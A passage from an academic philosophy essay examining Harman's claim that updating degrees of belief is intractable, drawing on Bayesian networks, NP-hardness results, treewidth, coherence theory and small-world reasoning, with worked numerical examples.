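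A related objection is harder to answer. The philosopher Jason Konek devised a case in which Amy knows that her evidence settles a question but can't tell which way. In Lennertz's version, the package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. Amy knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and is 0.5 confident that the package has come. She also knows that her evidence fixes the digit, since it is a matter of arithmetic. She therefore believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, not 0.5. (The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, so the digit is in fact 1 and the package is there.)

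Moon and Jackson answer cases like this by saying that a person's total evidence includes the fact that they have not worked out what the rest of it supports. On that total evidence, the probability that Amy's package arrives is about 0.5. But this allows an arithmetical truth to have a probability below 1, whereas Bayesians normally give such truths a probability of 1. The beliefs that are supposed to replace degrees of belief would then be about a kind of probability that does not quite fit the standard theory.

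Lennertz instead suggests that Amy accepts the figure of 0.5 as a working assumption without believing it. He compares her to a diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when calculating a tip and, short of time, settles on $50, while still thinking that one of the other answers is right. Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a figure in this way amounts to having a degree of belief. If it does, some degrees of belief are not beliefs. Harman could accept this, since adopting a working assumption is also all-or-nothing.

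### The lottery ticket

In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) describes Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that its chance of losing is 0.9999, and bets accordingly, but forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything. She would have been mistaken if she had believed that the ticket would lose, so her high confidence did not amount to that belief.

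Strength of belief can't explain Lottie's confidence, because she has no belief that she will lose, and so none to give up. Yet she might bet more on losing than on the last bus leaving at eleven, which she does believe. A belief about probability explains this. It also explains why she hesitates to believe outright that the ticket will lose, since she might as well throw it away if she did.

Requiring a higher probability does not close the gap either. Williamson's second example is Indira, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability of at least one tail is 1, but all heads is still possible, and Indira does not rule it out. Every exact sequence of heads and tails, including all heads, has probability 0, so if she ruled out everything with probability 0, she would rule out every way the tosses could go.

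Some philosophers would say that Lottie does believe her ticket will lose, because "believe" is a weaker word than this argument assumes. Williamson discusses John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who point out that it is natural to say that Mary believes it is raining but isn't sure. He replies that the word is stronger in some contexts. A preacher who tells a congregation to believe that Jesus can save them wants them to do more than think it likely. This dispute is about the English word, and Lottie refuses to rely on losing however it is settled.

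Williamson points out that "degree of belief" usually means credence, which philosophers have traditionally linked to betting, but could also mean how far a person is disposed to rely on a proposition by using it as a premise in deciding what to do. People rely on fewer things as the stakes rise. A racegoer may think that number 7 has the best chance of winning and still have no confidence that it will win. Lottie has a credence of 0.9999 that her lottery ticket will lose, but may not be disposed to rely on its losing at all.

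Harman uses strength in yet another sense, to mean what it would take to change a person's mind. Outright beliefs of varying strength reasonably explain what people rely on and how firmly they hold to it, and beliefs about probability explain the cases of Lottie and the coin. It is harder for him to explain a person who leans slightly towards one answer, and acts on it, without ever having considered how likely it is. Moon and Jackson can say that the leaning already is a belief that one answer is likelier. If Harman says the same, most such beliefs will have to be implicit, and he will need to explain how they affect what the person does.

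## Whether updating by probabilities is intractable

Harman's count of combinations allows any proposition to affect the probability of any other, in a way that may change with each further thing a person learns. Describing thirty propositions this generally takes a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of truth and falsity among them. The probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the rest, leaving 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers to store. But most propositions have little to do with most others. A doctor deciding whether a patient has measles can ignore the football results. A Bayesian can therefore hope to use far fewer numbers by recording only the connections that exist.

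### Recording only the direct influences

A Bayesian network is a graph that records these connections. Each proposition has a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first proposition bears directly on the second. No path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes at the other end of a node's incoming arrows are its parents, and the network stores the node's probability given each combination of truth and falsity among them. The probability of a complete combination is the product of one such entry for each node:

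P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1 given its parents) × P(x2 given its parents) × … × P(xn given its parents)

In a Bayesian network, a proposition with k direct influences needs 2^k conditional probabilities, so a network of n propositions with at most k direct influences each needs at most n × 2^k in total. Thirty propositions with at most three influences each need no more than 240 numbers, compared with about a billion for the full table. With the same limit of three, the 300 beliefs that required 2 × 10^90 numbers would need at most 2,400.

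The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method as a model of human reasoning and published an influential account of it, *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), in the same year as *Change in View*. Pearl agreed with Harman that nobody could store the full table. He noticed that people readily judge how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, but hesitate over the probability of a long conjunction. They can also usually tell whether two things are connected, even when they are reluctant to give a number. Pearl took this to suggest that human knowledge consists of probabilities for small clusters of propositions. His evidence came from everyday observation rather than experiments, but it fits a network much better than a table.

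The saving depends on assumptions about what is independent of what. In the earlier measles example, separate records for fever and rash left the probability of measles in a patient with both symptoms anywhere between 0.4 and 1. A network in which measles is the only parent of both symptoms gives a single value, because it treats the symptoms as independent among patients with measles and among patients without it. Of the 100 measles patients, 80 per cent of 80 per cent, or 64, would have both symptoms. Of the other 900, 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 9, would. The probability of measles is then 64/73, or about 0.88. If some other illness were giving patients both symptoms, this figure would be too high. In the extreme case, all 90 feverish patients without measles would also have the rash, and the probability would be 64/154, or about 0.42. The doctor could add the other illness as a node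 by supplying a few more numbers, but only after thinking of that illness.

### Evidence in a small network

The person who comes home to a dark house can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the evening is stormy, and beforehand they give a probability of 0.2 to a power cut and 0.75 to their partner being in. Both propositions are parents of "the house is dark". In a power cut the house is certain to be dark. Otherwise it is dark with probability 0.1 if the partner is in and 0.7 if not. A power cut also affects the freezer, which thaws with probability 0.6 in a cut and never otherwise, and the street lamps, which are out with probability 0.9 in a cut and 0.1 otherwise. Describing these five propositions takes ten numbers, while the full table would take 31.

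The person now sees that the house is dark.

- If there were no power cut, the probability of a dark house would be 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25.
- Allowing for a power cut as well, it was 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.
- The new probability of a power cut is therefore 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.
- For the freezer, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and for the street lamps being out, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- In a power cut the house would be dark whoever was in, so on that supposition the partner's probability stays at 0.75. Without one it falls to 0.75 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.3. The average of the two is 0.525.

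Then the person turns round and sees that the street lamps are lit. The probability of a power cut falls to 0.1, and the other probabilities change in the same way.

| Proposition | Beforehand | House dark | Street lamps lit too |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a power cut | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The partner is in | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| The freezer is thawing | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| The street lamps are out | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0 |

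The lit lamps make it less likely that the partner is in, but only because the person has also seen that the house is dark. Harman's argument requires a person to have assigned a probability in advance to conjunctions such as "my partner is in, the house is dark and the street lamps are lit". Here the person stored no such number and worked out what they needed from the ten they had, so the combined probabilities were, in Harman's terms, implicit.

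### The corner shop and East Asian politics

Millgram uses networks like this to argue that Harman's premise is false. Millgram's beliefs about the corner grocery store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics, but only because he buys his newspaper there. The two are connected by his belief that the paper is an authentic copy of *The New York Times*. Once he has fixed the probability of that belief, he can ignore the shop when he thinks about East Asia.

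This amounts to Jeffrey's rule with two cells, "the paper is authentic" and "the paper is a forgery". Suppose the paper reports a change of government in Tokyo, to which Millgram gives a probability of 0.98 if the paper is authentic and 0.1 if it is a forgery. If a rumour about the shopkeeper lowers the probability that the paper is authentic from 0.99 to 0.9, the probability of the change of government drops from about 0.97 to about 0.89. Calculating the new probability requires adding only two terms, however many other beliefs Millgram has about shops or politics.

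Millgram concedes that Harman would be right if every belief bore directly on every other. But he thinks people's beliefs are usually less connected than that, and that an updating method can exploit whatever structure they have. The clearest case is a network with only one route between any two nodes, as in the dark house. Pearl had shown that if each node in such a network has a simple processor that exchanges results with its neighbours, new evidence can reach every node in time proportional to the length of the longest path.

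However, Millgram admits in his notes that most interesting systems of belief are unlikely to have this shape, so realistic cases would need other techniques. He also leaves open whether updating a network is hard for people in practice. Engineers had built programs that could do it, but a program's memory and speed are no guide to a person's. If Harman's claim is that the task is hard in principle, Millgram's argument answers it, but it doesn't answer the more modest claim that the task is too hard for people.

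### What Cooper proved

In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact updating in Bayesian networks is, in general, NP-hard. Greco thinks this arguably vindicates Harman.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is a class of yes/no problems in which, whenever the answer is yes, a fast method can check a proposed solution. For example, anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes, though finding one without clashes may take a very long search. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the question as still unsolved. Cooper's theorem is certain,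 but the conclusion that no fast method exists depends on this conjecture.

The proof translates another problem into a network. Suppose that Waltraud, planning her party, has three conditions for the guest list: Franz or Hinz must come, Franz won't come without Kunz, and Hinz and Kunz can't both come. She wants to know whether any list meets all three. Logicians call this kind of problem satisfiability, and it is one of the hardest in NP. With three friends there are eight possible lists, and two of them work: Franz with Kunz, or Hinz alone. With 300 friends there would be 2^300 lists, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of conditions.

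In the network, each friend has a node without parents and with a probability of 0.5, as if Waltraud tossed a coin for each of them. Each condition has a node whose parents are the friends it mentions, with a probability of 1 if their coins satisfy it and 0 if they don't. There is also a node for "the first two conditions hold" and another for "all three hold". The probability of this last node is the number of lists that work divided by the number of possible lists, here 2/8 = 0.25. If no list worked, it would be 0. Anyone who could always compute the probability quickly could therefore solve every such problem quickly. The exact figure also gives the number of lists that work, and counting them is apparently even harder than finding out whether there are any. Students now derive this themselves, for example in the University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment 4*.

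No node needs more than three parents. Satisfiability remains NP-hard even if each condition involves only three friends, and the nodes that combine the conditions can take two parents each. With 300 friends and 1,000 conditions, the network would have 2,299 nodes and fewer than 19,000 stored numbers. So a limit of three direct influences keeps the memory small but doesn't ensure that updating is fast. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for Belief Networks Is NP-hard*, proved that finding the most probable complete combination also stays NP-hard, even when the size of the stored network grows only in proportion to the number of propositions. Harman worried about both memory and computation, and the formula n × 2^k covers only memory.

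But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Kwisthout and de Campos (2015), in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, say it means, "no more, no less", that one can't hope for an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Millgram, who knew of Cooper's result before its publication, cites a rule of thumb in AI that the general case of any interesting problem is intractable, and remarks that people solve interesting problems anyway. Engineers have kept using Bayesian networks since Cooper's proof, and van der Gaag and Renooij's (2025) lecture notes mention applications from information retrieval to medical diagnosis.

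### Approximate answers

An approximate probability of a power cut is enough for deciding whether to phone the electricity company. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximate updating is NP-hard in general if the method must guarantee the size of its error.

Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the theorem covers two kinds of guarantee. An absolute guarantee keeps the answer within a fixed distance of the truth. With a margin of 0.05, the answer for a true probability of 0.1 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. A relative guarantee keeps the answer within a fixed ratio of the truth. With a ratio of 1.5, the answer for the same probability could be anywhere from about 0.067 to 0.15, and the answer for a true probability of one in a million must be close to one in a million.

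Waltraud's guest list shows why both guarantees are hard to meet. Under a relative guarantee, the only permitted approximation to 0 is 0 itself, so even a rough answer would reveal whether any list works. For an absolute guarantee, suppose that the method's error is always below 0.5. Waltraud takes as evidence that the coins produced a list that works, and asks how probable it is that Franz was on it. The true answer is 0.5, and the method returns 0.6. The true probability therefore can't be 0, so some list that works includes Franz, and she can put him down. She adds this to the evidence and asks about Hinz, whose true probability is now 0. The method must return an answer below 0.5, which means that some suitable list leaves Hinz out, so she leaves him off. She then asks about Kunz and puts him on the list. She has found a solution with three rough answers, and with 300 friends she would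 need 300.

Allowing the method to use chance and occasionally fail doesn't help in general either. Huggins reports that a fast randomised method with either guarantee would contradict what most complexity theorists believe.

These constructions rely on probabilities of 0 and 1, or very close to them. For problems without such extremes, Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found a fast randomised method with a relative guarantee, as Huggins reports. The method requires a limit on how much any proposition's probability can vary with its parents, which they measure by dividing the highest value by the lowest. For the street lamps, which are out with probability 0.9 in a power cut and 0.1 otherwise, this ratio is 9. For the freezer, the lower probability is 0, so there is no finite ratio. People's beliefs contain many links like the freezer's.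 If today is Sunday it isn't Monday, and if the shop is shut nobody is buying milk there. The method may therefore cover less of ordinary thought than it first appears to.

Many psychologists describe perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian updating, and they tend to answer the charge of intractability by saying that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that this reply, by itself, has no mathematical basis. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, in which a reasoner has to find the most probable combination of truth values for a set of hypotheses. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one that comes close. It is even NP-hard to find a combination whose probability exceeds some fixed threshold, however low. Updating a single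 proposition is a different task, but Dagum and Luby's theorem supports the same objection there.

Modellers may doubt this if they have seen approximate programs run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply that these programs do so only on some inputs, and that the modeller should specify which. They recommend keeping Bayesian models in psychology but restricting them to domains where updating is provably tractable.

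Millgram is more open to approximation, because he thinks it very hard to show that no method is right most of the time, right in the cases that usually come up, or close enough for the purpose at hand. This is fair, since the theorems rule out only methods with a guarantee for every network, and people plainly make mistakes. But it gives defenders of approximation only a hope that some method works, without explaining when it would. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that theorists understand well which restrictions make exact updating tractable, but know less about approximate updating. The better-supported reply to Harman is therefore about the structure of people's beliefs.

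### Trees and near-trees

Suppose the person outside the dark house adds a node for the storm, which can both cut the power and strand their partner at work. Two routes now lead from the storm to the dark house, so the network contains a loop. Pearl's method of passing results between neighbours no longer works directly, since the same information could arrive by both routes and be counted twice.

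In *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, Suermondt and Cooper study a remedy that Pearl had proposed for loops. The person supposes that there is a storm, which breaks the loop and makes the calculation easy. They then repeat the calculation supposing that there is no storm, and average the two results, weighting each by the probability of its supposition given the evidence. Fixing one such node doubles the work, fixing five multiplies it by 32, and fixing thirty would multiply it by about a billion, so the method suits networks that are nearly trees. Choosing the best nodes to fix is itself NP-hard, but Suermondt and Cooper give a fast procedure for finding a reasonably small set.

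Computer scientists have a more general measure of how close a network is to a tree, called treewidth. They sort the nodes into overlapping clusters, so that each node shares a cluster with all its parents and the clusters form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster when the nodes are sorted to make that cluster as small as possible. In the original dark house example, one cluster contains the power cut, the partner and the dark house, another contains the power cut and the freezer, and a third contains the power cut and the street lamps. The largest cluster has three members, so the treewidth is 2.

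Updating time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but exponentially with its treewidth. A network of 300 yes/no propositions with a treewidth of 5 needs at most 300 clusters of 64 combinations each, or 19,200 combinations in total. In a 30-by-30 grid of 900 such propositions, with arrows running into each from the neighbours above it and to its left, no proposition has more than two parents, and 3,600 numbers are enough to store the network. But the grid's treewidth is at least 30, so some cluster has more than two billion combinations.

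Theorists have good reason to think treewidth is the right measure. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved that no algorithm that handles every network can be fast on those with large treewidth. Their proof assumes that satisfiability takes exponential time, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. They allow that some other structural feature might make particular kinds of network easy.

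The difficulty of the problem depends more on how beliefs are connected than on how simple each belief is. Many restrictions that sound helpful leave it hard. According to Kwisthout and de Campos, it remains hard if every proposition is a yes/no matter, if there is no evidence to take into account, or if every node with parents only combines them with "and".

### Pollock's greasy blocks

The philosopher John Pollock thought that networks fail even on problems that people find easy. In *Probable Probabilities* (2007), he credits Harman with noticing how fast the number of probabilities grows, and describes a table with 300 numbered blocks and a panel of 300 matching buttons. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to lift the matching block off the table. Each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always lifts a clean block, but lifts a greasy one with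 probability 0.1. The player has 300 turns. On each turn they can press one button or do nothing, and between turns they can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

Most of the people Pollock asked soon found the best plan, which is to press every button once and never look. A first press on a block earns $53 on average, after the cost of pressing. A second press earns only $8, even if the player knows the block is still there, because only greasy blocks remain after the first press. Yet most of the AI planning programs Pollock surveyed in 2006 could not even represent the problem.

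Pollock explains that the arm's chance of lifting block 17 might depend on which other blocks are on the table. There are 2^300 possible sets of blocks, or about 10^90, and the laws of probability don't determine the chance for one set from the chances for the others. Pollock infers that a Bayesian network would need a separate entry for each set, making it impossibly large.

But he has described the entire problem in a paragraph. He even writes that a few general probabilities, such as the arm's success rate with greasy blocks, "completely describe the problem". This is possible because whether block 17 is still on the table after a turn depends only on whether it was there before, whether it is greasy and whether the player pressed its button. A network needs eight entries to cover the combinations of these three influences. Over 300 blocks and 300 turns, that makes 720,000 entries, plus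 300 for the chances that the blocks are greasy, which an ordinary computer could easily store. Since the entries are the same for every block and every turn, nine numbers and an instruction to repeat them would be enough. (If exactly 150 blocks are greasy, the network also needs a running count, because each greasy block makes the others slightly less likely to be greasy.) The axioms allow the 2^300 probabilities to vary independently, but in the problem that people actually solve, they don't.

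Pollock could answer that people have assumed this, since nothing in the description rules out that block 17 is harder to lift when block 16 is beside it. He develops the point in a later paper, *Probabilities for AI* (2009). There he grants that networks may solve the problem of storage, but argues that whoever builds one must know which propositions are independent, and that knowing this requires knowing the probabilities that the network was supposed to make unnecessary. That seems too strong, because a mechanic can be sure that a car's colour makes no difference to its brakes without knowing how often the brakes fail on red cars, or on any others. Pearl's observation that people judge connections more readily than numbers also counts against Pollock's claim.

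But intuitions about independence can conflict. Pollock imagines a town where only commercial buildings may be grey, and only commercial buildings may have more than one storey. Suppose 20 per cent of the buildings are commercial, 10 per cent are grey and 10 per cent have several storeys. If colour and height are independent among all buildings, 1 per cent are both grey and multi-storey. If they are independent among commercial buildings, half of those are grey and half have several storeys, so a quarter of them, or 5 per cent of all buildings, are both. Each assumption seems reasonable, but they can't both be true. An algorithm for updating a network can't be used to choose between them, because the choice determines which network to update.

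Pollock accepts Harman's arithmetic but still thinks people use probabilities. He thinks they assume independence by default, give up the assumption when they find evidence against it, and work out each probability as they need it. He therefore rejects the premise that people must have the probabilities in advance.

### How tangled people's beliefs are

Whether a person could update by probabilities therefore depends on how their beliefs connect, and nobody has measured the treewidth of a person's network of beliefs. Beliefs about shops, newspapers and foreign governments seem to fall into clusters with few links between them. A belief that bears on almost everything, such as that one's memory is reliable, need not make updating intractable, because a person can do the calculation once supposing it true and once supposing it false, which only doubles the work. Beliefs about economics look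 much harder to update, because wages, prices, interest rates, house prices and elections all affect one another. A realistic network for them might have a large treewidth even if each had only a few direct influences.

Connections can also change. If Millgram learned that his grocer's brother was a diplomat in Seoul, the grocer's gossip would bear on East Asian politics through a connection his network didn't contain. Updating a fixed network can't add that connection unless he had allowed for it beforehand, and allowing for every such possibility would bring back the combinatorial explosion. Deciding what to include is a form of what AI researchers call the frame problem, and Greco's proposal that people reason within small worlds is one response to it.

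Harman is right that no finite mind can keep a full joint distribution over all its beliefs. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory are true, no mind has a fast method for updating every set of beliefs exactly, or even approximately with a guaranteed limit on the error, however compactly it stores them. But a person could update a small set of beliefs, or a large set whose dependencies form few loops, with modest memory and arithmetic. To rule this out for people in general, Harman would have to show that the dependencies among their beliefs form too many loops, or that human memory can't hold even the few numbers a sparse network requires.

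## Whether difficulty favours all-or-nothing belief

Outright beliefs may be just as hard to manage as probabilities. So even if most people's beliefs are too interconnected for them to update by probabilities, it doesn't follow that they do or should reason with outright beliefs instead.

### Checking outright beliefs

A person with outright beliefs would presumably like them to be consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. One way to check is to draw up a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false propositions, and look for a row in which all the beliefs are true. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 that this quickly becomes impossible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, 140 logically independent beliefs produce a 43-digit number of cases (2^140), which an extremely fast supercomputer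 would take 20 billion years to go through. The number of rows doubles with each new proposition, just as Harman's combinations double with each new item of evidence.

The encyclopedia entry mistakenly describes these cases as pairs of beliefs. There are only 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs, which a person could check in a few weeks, but checking pairs isn't enough to establish consistency. For example, "Franz or Hinz is coming", "Franz isn't coming" and "Hinz isn't coming" are consistent two at a time, but they can't all be true.

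Cleverer methods often finish sooner than a truth table, but in general checking consistency is the same NP-hard problem as Waltraud's guest list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, if beliefs involve "every" and "some", no procedure can confirm the consistency of every consistent set, however long it runs. Some restricted kinds of belief can be checked quickly, for example when each belief is a plain fact, a rule such as "if it's Sunday and the shop is open, there is fresh bread", or a ban such as "the shop can't be both open and shut". So how manageable outright beliefs are depends on their structure, as it does for Bayesian networks.

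Harman can reply that his theory requires people only to avoid inconsistencies that they recognise, not to check for them. In his 2011 paper, he described checking one's beliefs and checking one's probability assignments as equally intractable. But a Bayesian can relax the requirements on probabilities in the same way. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) builds on a 1967 proposal by the philosopher Ian Hacking. Under this proposal, a person has to give a logical truth a probability of 1 only when they know that it is a logical truth, and has to add the probabilities of two propositions only when they know that the two can't both be true. A person who hasn't noticed a logical connection therefore breaks no rule by ignoring it.

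Beliefs are consistent if at least one row of the truth table makes them all true, whereas an exact probability can depend on how many rows fit the evidence. Complexity theorists think counting rows is harder than finding one. Harman's method would therefore have an advantage in the worst case if it required only consistency, but it also requires coherence.

### Measuring coherence

Harman thinks people should revise their beliefs when the gain in coherence is worth the size of the change. By coherence he means consistency and connections among beliefs, especially where one belief implies or explains another. He supports this coherence theory with a second argument from difficulty. On the rival view, which he calls the foundations theory, a belief's justification comes from the beliefs that support it, so people would have to remember their reasons for everything they believe. Harman objects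 that this would fill the mind with old perceptions and intermediate steps. On the coherence theory, already believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it, even if they have forgotten why they started.

Millgram replies that a computer can easily keep such records. The program stores a pointer from each belief to the beliefs it supports. When it deletes a belief, it follows the pointers and deletes any belief that has no other support. People may not have enough memory for this, but a big enough computer would. By contrast, Millgram argues that measuring coherence is probably hard even for a computer the size of the universe.

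His reason is that coherent beliefs support one another, often by several routes. Suppose two separate routes lead from Anna's being ill to the belief that a meeting will not go ahead. Each route has two links, and each link holds with probability 0.9. Each route then holds with probability 0.81, and at least one holds with probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.96. This calculation is easy because the routes are separate. In a real system of beliefs, routes share links and cross one another, and the only fully general method known may have to consider a large share of the combinations of holding and failing links. With thirty links there are about a billion combinations. Computer scientists call this problem Network Reliability, and it belongs with the counting problems that they think are harder than satisfiability.

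Millgram can't prove that coherence involves this calculation, because Harman never says exactly what coherence is, so he tries other measures. The average number of steps between two beliefs is easy to compute, but a system in which every belief connects to the others only through a single central one scores high on this measure without seeming very coherent. Another measure is the smallest number of tightly connected groups of beliefs needed to cover all the connections. This seems closer to what people mean by coherence, but finding that number is NP-hard. Millgram concludes that the measures he can think of are either easy to compute or plausible, but not both. His survey is short, and someone might still find a measure that is both.

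Millgram doubts that people can avoid measuring coherence by making small changes that always increase it, because a change that makes nearby beliefs fit together better may conflict with distant ones. For example, if someone decides that a neighbour is honest, their beliefs about the street may make more sense, but their beliefs about last year's court case may no longer make sense.

Harman later described a process that moves toward coherence without measuring it. In computer models by the philosopher Paul Thagard, beliefs and other considerations are nodes that simultaneously excite or inhibit one another until the network settles. Harman cites experiments by Dan Simon, a legal scholar, in which people acted as jurors in difficult cases. Before the case, they gave their opinions on general matters, such as whether a message on an online bulletin board is more like a newspaper article or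 a telephone call. By the end, these opinions had shifted to fit their verdicts. The jurors disagreed about the defendant's guilt, but both sides were very confident.

These results suggest that people can make their beliefs fit together quickly, but not that they find the best fit. Harman says that a slight early influence, such as hearing the prosecution first, can determine the state in which the network settles. In Simon's experiments, asking jurors to consider how the case would have looked in a different order reduced such effects but didn't remove them. The model is also in tension with the view in *Change in View* that explicit belief is all-or-nothing, because a node's excitation varies by degrees, even though it isn't a probability.

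Someone might defend the coherence theory by saying that people need only approximate coherence. In reply, Millgram considers any manageable method that sometimes disagrees with the true measure of coherence, and calls what it measures "shmoherence". Harman rejected the foundations theory because it was too hard, and recommended coherence as a feasible substitute. If coherence is also too hard, then by the same reasoning people should aim at shmoherence instead. Harman could perhaps accept this, since he left coherence undefined and might say he meant shmoherence. But then a Bayesian could also settle for whatever people can manage.

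### Robots and small worlds

Greco argues that reasoning is difficult whether people use outright beliefs or probabilities, because they have to pick out from a vast number of beliefs the few that matter for the problem at hand. This is a version of the frame problem, and Greco illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but had not worked out that it would come along with the battery. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding irrelevant implications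 to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

All three robots use outright beliefs, and Greco concludes that such beliefs don't make reasoning manageable unless the reasoner can also find the right questions to ask. Savage made a similar point about decisions in 1954. Taken to its extreme, the advice to look before you leap would require a person to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, covering everything that might happen. He thought people couldn't plan even a picnic this way. He said they have to confine their attention to a small world, and choosing one might be a matter of judgement for which nobody could state complete rules.

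Greco therefore divides reasoning into choosing a small world and solving the problem within it. He treats the choice as a black box, because nobody has a good account of how people make it. But everyone has to assume some such process, whatever their view of belief, and Greco sees no reason why the problems it produces couldn't involve probabilities.

Suppose a poker player must pay £10 to stay in a hand, and will gain £40 if their cards are better than the opponent's. The small world has only two possibilities, that the player's cards are better and that they aren't. If the player gives the first a probability of 0.3, staying in is worth 0.3 × £40 − 0.7 × £10 = £5 on average, so it is better than folding. The player can ignore everything they believe about trains, measles or East Asian politics. Greco expects people to solve such problems only approximately, but in a world this small they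 could solve them exactly.

This is a good answer to the claim that using probabilities is too hard, but it shows only that people could reason this way. It also falls short of what Harman's opponents sometimes want, because Greco's model doesn't need anyone to keep a degree of belief in memory from one problem to the next. The player may have worked out 0.3 while looking at the cards and may forget it after the hand. Harman could therefore accept that people often calculate with probabilities and still deny that they store a degree of belief for everything they have an opinion about.

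### The price of leaving things out

A drawback of Greco's proposal is that any possibility outside the small world gets a probability of 0. For example, a poker player considers the standard cards that an opponent might hold, but not "a countess of clovers". Greco argues that the player gives this possibility a probability of 0 rather than only ignoring it, because the probabilities inside the small world have to add up to 1, which leaves nothing for whatever is outside it.

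The player could reserve 1 per cent for a catch-all, "something else happens", but would then have to decide what staying in the hand would be worth in that case. The other 99 per cent contributes 0.99 × £5 = £4.95, so staying in is still the better choice unless, in the catch-all case, it would on average be more than £495 worse than folding. This is hard to judge, because the catch-all stands for possibilities that the player hasn't thought of.

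The catch-all doesn't cover everything either. The calculation still treats it as certain that a player who stays in with the better cards will collect the money. Greco points out that the opponent might get so angry at losing that he shoots the player. To avoid all such gaps, the player would have to describe the possibilities in enough detail to settle every outcome, and the world would no longer be small.

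Greco accepts the probabilities of 0 and asks people to be willing to replace their small world when it fails. Conditionalization can't make this replacement, because it can never raise a probability of 0. If the countess of clovers turns up, the player has to build a new small world and choose new probabilities for it. Greco admits that there is no good account of when or how people should do this. The Bayesian rule may therefore not cover some of the most important changes of mind. Harman's principles don't solve this problem either. Following them means making small changes that improve coherence, but R1 would first have had to notice that the bomb was relevant.

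### From "too hard" to "not required"

Even if outright beliefs were clearly easier to manage, Harman would need a further step to conclude that using them is rational. Millgram calls this step the hardness rule: if a method of revising beliefs is too hard, it is rational to use the best method that is easy enough. He thinks the rule would justify almost anything.

In his example, John fails a mathematics exam because he has a mental block about mathematics and can't think clearly when he is hungry or flustered. In principle, researchers could build a computer model of John that included these weaknesses and gave the same wrong answers. It would model him more accurately than one based on people in general, and it would show that the exam was too hard for him. By the hardness rule, the procedures that led to his wrong answers were therefore rational for him. Researchers could in principle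 do the same for any mistake anyone makes. Everyone would then already be fully rational, so nobody could become more rational by taking a class in game theory, and it would be wrong to say that people are more rational than clams.

Harman might limit the rule to weaknesses that all human beings share. Millgram sees no good reason for that limit, since people call some errors irrational even though the whole species makes them. He also points out that whether a task counts as too hard depends partly on who is asking. A high-school teacher excuses a student who fails to solve a problem from a college textbook. Three months later the student, now at college but no more able, fails the same problem, and his new teacher tells him that he should have started earlier or found a tutor.

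Dogramaci draws a better distinction, between reasoning badly and lacking speed or memory, though not in reply to Millgram. He thinks that rationality doesn't require anyone to "calculate faster" or "have a better memory". John reasoned badly with the time and memory he had, but someone who leaves 2^140 rows unchecked has not. Dogramaci's only argument for this is an appeal to what people mean by "rational", but the distinction would let Harman say that nobody is obliged to maintain a vast body of probabilities without also excusing John. It doesn't favour outright beliefs, however, because limits on time and memory apply to them too.

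Millgram also objects that a shortcut can be rational for its designer to adopt without making whatever uses it rational. An engineer designing a cheap calculator may rationally decide to accept small rounding errors, but they are still errors, and making them doesn't make the calculator rational. People are mostly in the calculator's position because they did not choose how their minds revise beliefs, though they do choose some methods, such as long or short division. If evolution gave people outright beliefs to save effort, this would explain why they have them without showing that they are rational to rely on them. The objection doesn't affect Harman's descriptive claim that people reason with outright beliefs, since that claim doesn't depend on the hardness rule.

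### Coherence as an ideal

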